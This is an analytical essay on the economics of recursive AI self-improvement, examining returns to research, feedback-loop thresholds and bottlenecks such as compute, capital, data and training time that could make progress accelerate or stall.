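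In his essay, Chollet offers science as a counterexample. Scientists build instruments and computers that help them do more science, and they have been improving their tools this way for centuries. But according to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet believes that scientific progress is linear and that AI will raise human intelligence at a linear pace too. This claim is hard to assess without a unit of scientific progress. Science has also always depended on human researchers, whom nobody can copy or speed up, and AI might remove that limit.

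Thorstad warns against extending a curve just because it has risen steeply so far. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. The population is actually a little over 8 billion. As Thorstad states it, the singularity hypothesis requires fast growth to last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and he sees no good evidence that it would. This is a fair criticism of predictions of Chalmers's AI++, but an explosion that compressed a few years of AI progress into months would not have to last nearly as long.

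The argument also requires that someone want each new round of improvement. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is most likely to block an explosion. People might decide against it, and an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor is not in its interests. When he discussed preventing an explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't try, because a foreign power might then bring one about first.

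### Where "unquestionably" fails

Even if every premise up to step 5 is true and each machine designs a better one without human help, an explosion doesn't follow, because those premises don't specify how long each improvement takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and make this criticism in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration if ideas become harder to find or if something else, such as computing power, limits the pace of improvement.

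If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same speed and cost, its research would be fully automated, but progress would continue at the old rate. These systems might then take a year to find improvements that double the amount of research they can do. If each further doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the next two will take 18 months and 27 months. If each takes only one and a half times as much, they will take nine months and just under seven. Research is fully automated in both cases, but progress slows down in the first and speeds up in the second. Economists summarise the difference as returns to research (*r*), which has to be above 1 for fully automated research to accelerate.

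AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself Go, is a limited example of an automated self-improvement loop that didn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Its playing strength rose steeply at first and then levelled off. But it never redesigned its own learning method, so this wasn't the kind of loop Good had in mind.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" follow, because the improvements could come slowly. If each 10% improvement took two years, the hundredfold gain would take 98 years. Chalmers recognizes this and separately assumes that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains, so each round would take less time.

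### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues trace the popularity of the term "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly its origin, to Yudkowsky's 2001 extension of Good's argument. People now use the term in quite different senses, and a note by two of the paper's co-authors at METR lists three. Whether Anthropic's use of Claude to develop new versions of Claude counts as recursive self-improvement depends on which sense is meant.

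| Meaning | Who uses it | Does Anthropic's use of Claude qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI ability to AI improvement | Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk | Yes: Claude writes most of the company's code |
| Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Nathan Lambert | Not shown |
| Fully autonomous improvement | Favaro and Clark of Anthropic | No: people still choose the main research goals |

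Ord also uses the term in the widest sense, including cases where humans do almost all the work or the gains soon taper off. By that standard, the phenomenon is at least ten years old, since one of his examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks.

The middle row is the hardest to judge. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think it has been rising. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the estimate isn't specific to Anthropic. Growth could also be faster than exponential for a while just because companies were buying more chips, so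 it would be weak evidence about the strength of the loop.

The bottom row doesn't determine the middle one. A fully autonomous system could improve more and more slowly, while a company whose people still chose every goal could see its progress accelerate. Musk can therefore say that recursive self-improvement is already here, and Anthropic can say it isn't, even if they agree on what has happened. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

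## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research makes a whole economy more productive. Most attempts to calculate the strength of the AI feedback loop start from it because it separates two opposing effects. More research labour speeds up discovery, but each discovery makes the next one harder.

### The equation

In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it reads

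d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, which most estimates measure by algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *E* is the amount of effective research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some jobs can't be split up. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only 1.41 times as fast.

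The exponent β (beta, unrelated to the β in METR's time-horizon curve) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If the research staff stays the same size, every doubling of *A* divides this rate by 2^β. If β is 1, a team that takes one year to double the quality of its software will take two years to double it again and four years for the doubling after that.

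Growth stays steady only if research labour grows fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. That happens when *A* doubles λ/β times for every doubling of *E*. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. If *r* is 2, each doubling of research labour eventually makes the software four times as good.

### When AI does all the research

Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, but AI researchers might. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the work, effective research labour is proportional to software quality, so that *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

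(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Now only the sign of λ − β matters. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1, and growth gets faster as the software gets better. If they are equal, growth continues at the same percentage rate. If β is larger, each improvement still helps find the next one, but not enough to offset the added difficulty, so progress fades.

In the earlier example, the company's research is fully automated and each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last. With λ at 1, its *r* is about 1.7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, *r* is about 0.63.

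The threshold of *r* = 1 for accelerating progress depends heavily on the assumption that *E* is proportional to *A*. This holds exactly for improvements in *inference efficiency*, the compute needed to run a system of a given ability. If each AI researcher needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. The assumption is much less certain for *training efficiency*, where better methods produce a more capable system from the same training budget, because nobody knows how many of the old researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues treat the two as proportional and admit that this is questionable. If doubling *A* raised effective labour by only 41%, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If a small gain in ability were worth many extra researchers, an *r* below 1 might be enough.

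*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) replaces the single *r* with two, one for efficiency gains and one for capability gains. In its model, an explosion requires both to be above 1, so efficiency gains alone would not be enough.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, as a proxy for research labour. For language models, they searched for papers classed under natural language processing and deep learning. To measure software quality, they used existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen.

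They then used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values for the exponents and giving more weight to those under which the observed growth in papers would produce the observed growth in software quality. The central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two subfields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for both are compatible with progress either fading or taking off after full automation.

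Those intervals also don't account for errors in the inputs. Paper counts miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections that language models depend on, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. The output data are weaker still. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

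Another drawback of a steady history is that it can reveal the ratio of λ to β but hardly anything about either exponent alone. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the separate exponents are poorly estimated and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, but they hope the errors leave the ratio roughly intact.

Growth in compute may also have biased *r* upwards, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies were buying far more chips during the years in question, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from having more chips, and that part would shrink if the supply of chips stopped growing.

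Other errors make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting academic researchers would also raise *r*, because their numbers have probably grown more slowly than those of company staff. There is no good reason to think the upward and downward errors cancel.

### From *r* to a number of months

Chan and colleagues average the exponents across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current doubling time for training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

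A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made them get in each other's way less. The first row below is Chan and colleagues' calculation. The others are arithmetic using the same equation, *r* and first doubling, but with more ordinary values of λ.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What happens | Rise in software quality by then |
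|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | Tenfold pace after about 17 months | about 370 times |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | Tenfold pace after about 23 months | about 3,700 times |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | Tenfold pace after about 44 months | about 14 million times |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 119% | Nine doublings take about 89 months, slowing throughout | 512 times |

So *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how soon. The last column matters as much as the months. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because of physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. A 370-fold improvement may well be available. A 14-million-fold improvement is a lot to expect from software alone, and if that much isn't available, progress never reaches the tenfold pace in the third row, even though *r* starts above 1.

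In the bottom row, software quality would still rise 512-fold in seven and a half years, but by the end it would be growing at only about a fifth of its original rate.

The starting speed is also open to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues assume efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months, which would lengthen the 17 months to 29. But Chan and colleagues don't allow for a sudden jump in speed when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people. Such a jump would shorten every time in the table proportionally.

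If the top row continued past the tenfold point, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth like this, which reaches infinity in finite time. It can't literally happen, since some problems must be solved in sequence and experiments take time to run. Economists developed the equation for research that raises productivity by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it may be badly wrong when research labour grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. I therefore trust the predicted direction more than the predicted dates, and even the direction depends on the next point.

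### The correction for compute

Chan and colleagues leave compute out of this calculation for simplicity, but Ho and Whitfill include it. They start with a second estimate of *r*, which uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. Over that period, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They guess from the company's 2024 budget that compute makes up about two thirds of its research spending. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of the inputs, weighted by these shares, gives an *r* of roughly 0.96 (arithmetic from their figures), just under the threshold.

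In this estimate, research depends on both labour and compute, but automation multiplies only the labour. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard case in which labour can partly substitute for compute. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a 1% increase in labour alone raises total research effort by only a third of 1%. Every estimate of *r* must then be divided by about three, which lowers the central estimates from the paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6.

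In Chan and colleagues' example, the correction reduces λ from 1.40 to about 0.47, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the one before. The same historical data can thus give a tenfold speed-up in 17 months or a slowdown from the first day, depending on how well clever researchers can substitute for extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when labour is a poor enough substitute for compute, full automation brings an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. This dependence on compute is the biggest weakness in the case for a software-driven explosion, though it would matter much less if AI researchers found ways to learn from smaller experiments.

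### Is the loop strong enough today?

Everything so far assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could make progress accelerate while people still do part of the work. They describe each link in the loop by an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in software raises AI capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, the two links have a combined elasticity of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

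Software quality affects the speed of further improvement by two routes. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which makes them more useful in research. Acceleration sustains itself when the combined elasticity of the two routes is above 1. After rearrangement, the condition becomes

*r* × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

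where both brackets are elasticities. Under Chan and colleagues' assumption about full automation, the two brackets multiply to exactly 1 and the condition reduces to *r* > 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to fill in the brackets with data.

They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they treat a doubling of efficiency as equivalent. This makes the last bracket 6.5 in the formula's units, so research effort must rise by at least 1/6.5 for each additional point, which gives the 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

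The comparison figure of 9% comes from a much rougher source. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

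Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and engineering labour is only one part of research, so a fourfold gain in it would not make research as a whole four times as productive. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

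But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points have probably been worth more than the early ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the agents had become much more useful. So the current value could be above 15% even though the average is below it, especially if engineers' reports are less inflated than the paper suggests.

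Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they are least certain about how AI capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips.

Even a loop that passed the test might not speed up everything, because it needs only the abilities useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in easily checked work such as coding and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one that reaches messier tasks and the wider economy.

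### What counts as better software

Both *r* and the 15% threshold depend on how fast software has been improving, which researchers disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the annual gain in training efficiency that include 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale and, depending on the method, 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process of building a model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

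If the rest of the calibration stays the same, a 2.5-fold annual gain raises the threshold from 15% to 18% per point, while a tenfold gain lowers it to 7%. These thresholds are calculated by simple arithmetic and are not Cunningham and colleagues' own. With a tenfold gain, 9% would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining.

However, the tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run. Together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that should have raised the Epoch index by about 25 points a year, but the index has risen by 14 to 16. If we reduce the assumed effect of compute on the index until the numbers agree, the threshold is about 12%. That is still above 9%, but a modest error in any of the inputs would erase the difference.

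Inference efficiency would be a better measure here because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it improves about threefold a year, based on the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a given performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. The published estimates of *r* for AI research all use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether *r* would be similar for inference.

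Better data would narrow this down considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how fast each is growing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Either would be more useful than another analysis of the same paper counts.

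### Speed and self-amplification

It is tempting to look for an approaching explosion in the benchmark charts. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this can mislead. He defines a *reproduction number* for AI research, which works much like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The gain *a* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of that potential gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, so an idea that nobody has time to test contributes nothing. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

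Burtsev then asks what happens to a small lead. Suppose AI ability gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ (xi). If *v* is the current speed of progress and τ (tau) the time an improvement takes to return in a new system, then

dξ/d*t* = −*v*σ × ξ(now) + *v*χ*a* × ξ(a time τ ago)

The negative term arises because a system that is ahead has reached harder problems sooner. The positive term is the help that the earlier lead now gives to research. The lead grows if χ*a* is larger than σ and fades if it is smaller. The speed *v* multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect whether the lead grows or fades. In the growth equation under full automation, with ability measured by the logarithm of *A*, χ*a* becomes λ and σ becomes β, so *R* equals *r*.

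A company that doubled its budget could therefore progress much faster without its feedback loop getting any closer to amplifying itself. But just after *R* passes 1, a lead grows so slowly that the change looks like ordinary progress. So the steepness of a benchmark curve is weak evidence of whether self-amplification has begun.

Even weak feedback can shorten the path to advanced AI considerably. Burtsev simulates progress to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and then to superintelligence. Without feedback, these take 24 and 96 years. With feedback that never brings *R* above 1, they take about 21 and 74 years. With very strong feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. In all these runs, progress becomes harder near a fixed ceiling, so *R* eventually ends up below 1. The 24-year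 figure is loosely based on expert surveys, and Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns because nobody has measured them, so the dates aren't forecasts.

His treatment of several laboratories is more useful. Laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.5 units at the other (the numbers are invented for illustration). Each laboratory on its own has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its improvements would fade. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.5 from its competitor's, or 1.2 in all, so their improvements would grow with each round.

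Cunningham and colleagues' 15% test for Anthropic could give the wrong answer if someone applied it only to Anthropic's internal gains, because every company could find its own self-improvement loop below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

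## What could make progress stall

Besides the researchers and ideas in the growth equation, AI research needs chips, electricity, money, data and time. A shortage of any of these could stall progress even if nobody decided to stop, but none had done so by late 2026. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, though the true change could be anywhere from a 30% increase to a tripling. The argument that progress will level off is therefore about what will happen as research needs ever more of these inputs.

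### Compute for experiments

The feedback loop depends heavily on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers and chips matter equally, and a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no new chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effort doesn't quite double, and adding even more researchers would never get it past double.

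In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and labor substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible.

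But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which have grown enormously. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu count these large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no number of researchers can replace a missing experiment.

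The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The second estimate could be badly off if the true fraction changed, though a constant fraction other than a third wouldn't matter.

Laboratories can work around limited computing power by learning from smaller experiments. A laboratory that can extrapolate from models a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-sized experiment would need. This is a one-time gain unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the full-sized model by the same factor.

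A shortage of training compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising *A* further has no effect. Real algorithms are less extreme, but many have helped mainly at large scale. That could be because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. If so, they might find different methods once the supply of chips stopped growing.

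### Chips, power and capital

More compute takes longer to get as the amounts grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at each level of spending:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
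| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute investment adds roughly a year to the wait before the compute is ready. Investors want to see what one round earned before they fund the next, so longer waits delay later rounds. If OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion in mid-2025, kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects the delays to push this back to about 2035.

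Builders can sometimes beat these times. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. By mid-2026 the slowdown also hadn't shown up in the world's total stock of AI chips, which was growing 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, energy and investment can feasibly continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons this growth might not continue.

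Investor sentiment worsened sharply in November 2026, when the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, describes the fall as investors' judgment on how AI is financed. He cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most of the giant American cloud companies, meaning their AI spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. Debt increasingly fills the gap. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Some lenders have become nervous. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that bonds the cloud provider CoreWeave issued in April were trading near 72 cents on the dollar.

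A funding crisis could slow AI research a lot without bankrupting the companies that do it. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying customers. The rest went on training, research, free users and other things. If investors stopped providing money, cutting research would be one of the quickest ways to reach a profit. But the chips would still exist, and whoever bought them cheaply could use them for research later.

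Opposition to data centre construction can also slow progress. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local protests in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Constantin (2026) writes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Although these decisions were local, enough of them could hold back the whole industry.

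Even with willing lenders and neighbours, spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If OpenAI's $15 billion of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth more than the world's annual output in about eleven years. Growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

### Training data

Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text written by people, according to the summary in *AI Forecasting*. Under the standard recipe for pretraining, parameters and text grow together, so using a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. A company that starts at 10 trillion tokens can therefore multiply its compute by 900 before it runs out of text. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that takes about four and a half years.

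Whether synthetic data and machine-checked problems can make up for the shortage depends partly on where algorithmic progress comes from. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Better filtering of internet text, for instance, improves models, but developers can't repeat that gain indefinitely. They also cite work that finds most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case the shortage matters less.

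People learn language from perhaps a few hundred million words, tens of thousands of times fewer than a frontier model is trained on. Evolution gave them a head start, and they also learn by seeing and touching things. Still, running out of text would stop only one way of learning, and the human brain shows that others are possible.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If the steps of a research project have to happen in sequence and people do 10% of the work at their usual speed, the project can finish at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If people do 25%, it can finish at most four times faster. The share of the work that people still do can therefore matter more than how good AI is at the rest.

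Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, says in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after a single round of improvement. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia says that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to do this, but he gives self-improving AI only a 50% chance of arriving within five years.

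Adding more AI agents may not keep progress going. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looks at experiments in which many agents work on a problem together. They often finish sooner, but adding agents improves their ability to solve harder problems very little, and may stop improving it at all. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and his projection to a billion agents goes far beyond those data.

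A limit like this doesn't have to be permanent. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation can bring an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

### Spurts, and progress that stays narrow

AI could also make research accelerate for a while and then stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, both necessary, whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

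1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Both processes start at 1, so *A* is 0.5. AI is good at improving the second process but can't improve the first. The first doubling of *A*₂ raises *A* by a third, to 0.67. The next two raise it to 0.8 and then 0.89. When *A*₂ reaches 100, *A* is only 0.99. A hundredfold improvement in the second process has not quite doubled the total, because the first process now accounts for almost all of the limit on *A*.

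Some processes also have little room for improvement. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Observers could easily mistake the start of a spurt for an explosion, but it would become one only if AI also learned to improve the areas where progress is slow.

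A second possibility is that the loop continues but has little effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful across the economy. For example, algorithms might double in quality once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, while each doubling adds 10% to AI's economic usefulness in the first year, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate sharply, but usefulness would grow by only about 10% every year.

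There are signs of a gap between AI's benchmark results and its usefulness in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Part of the gap could be delay, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

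If the gap persists, it will make the funding problem worse, because customers pay for broad usefulness and their payments are supposed to buy the next round of chips. But the gap could close quickly if a narrow system discovers a method that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples.

### The length of a training run

A company can get more out of its chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, so the technology as a whole gets 4.05 times better each year. A run that starts *T* years before the deadline has *T* years to compute, but with technology that is worse by a factor of 4.05^*T*. The useful training it achieves is proportional to

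*T* × 4.05^(−*T*)

The best length for a training run is 1/ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. A developer who starts a longer run would have done better to wait. Epoch AI's central estimate is the same, with an interval of about 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need more chips to keep up that growth.

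Training time could also slow a fast feedback loop, since no amount of research can make a three-month run finish in a week on the same chips. But if algorithms improved thirtyfold a year instead of threefold, the formula above would give a best run length of just over three months, so some of the delay shrinks as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues also mention improving one model repeatedly after pretraining instead of starting again, though nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

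### "This method will stall" and "AI will stall"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are probably the best-known sceptics about today's large language models. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and he left Meta to found a company that builds them. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Both could be right about language models and AI could still keep improving, as long as somebody makes one of the alternatives work.

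LeCun argues mathematically that if a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a mistake can never be undone. Current models go back and fix their mistakes, and OpenAI's agents wrote far more than 10,000 tokens while working on their Navier–Stokes proof. The argument therefore doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do, although uncorrected errors are still a good reason to distrust them on long tasks that nobody can check.

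The mathematics results support Marcus's view more. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is trustworthy because Lean, a program made of explicit rules, checked it. If language models keep improving by relying on tools like this, people will continue to argue about whether the original method stalled.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason to expect slower growth: all the ways of turning compute into ability are getting expensive. Making pretraining bigger no longer brings the gains it used to. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, but Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that it scales surprisingly poorly. Most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, and longer reasoning costs money every time somebody uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

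In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord estimates that developers could scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore predicts only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks growth in compute may matter about half as much as it used to unless somebody finds a new way to use it, but he does not say that progress will stop.

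This is the most persuasive of the slowdown arguments because it doesn't depend on any single input running out. The benchmarks of 2026 can't test it, because it is too early and because, as Ord points out, a benchmark that ignores cost may not show that each gain has become more expensive. The main reservation is that expensive reasoning is sometimes worth the money. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a single $100,000 query could matter a great deal if it solved an open research problem, and the proofs of 2026 look like examples.

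### Earlier predictions of a wall

AI progress has stalled before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that the field had failed to deliver what it promised, and funding fell sharply. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when companies found that "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, were costly to maintain and broke easily.

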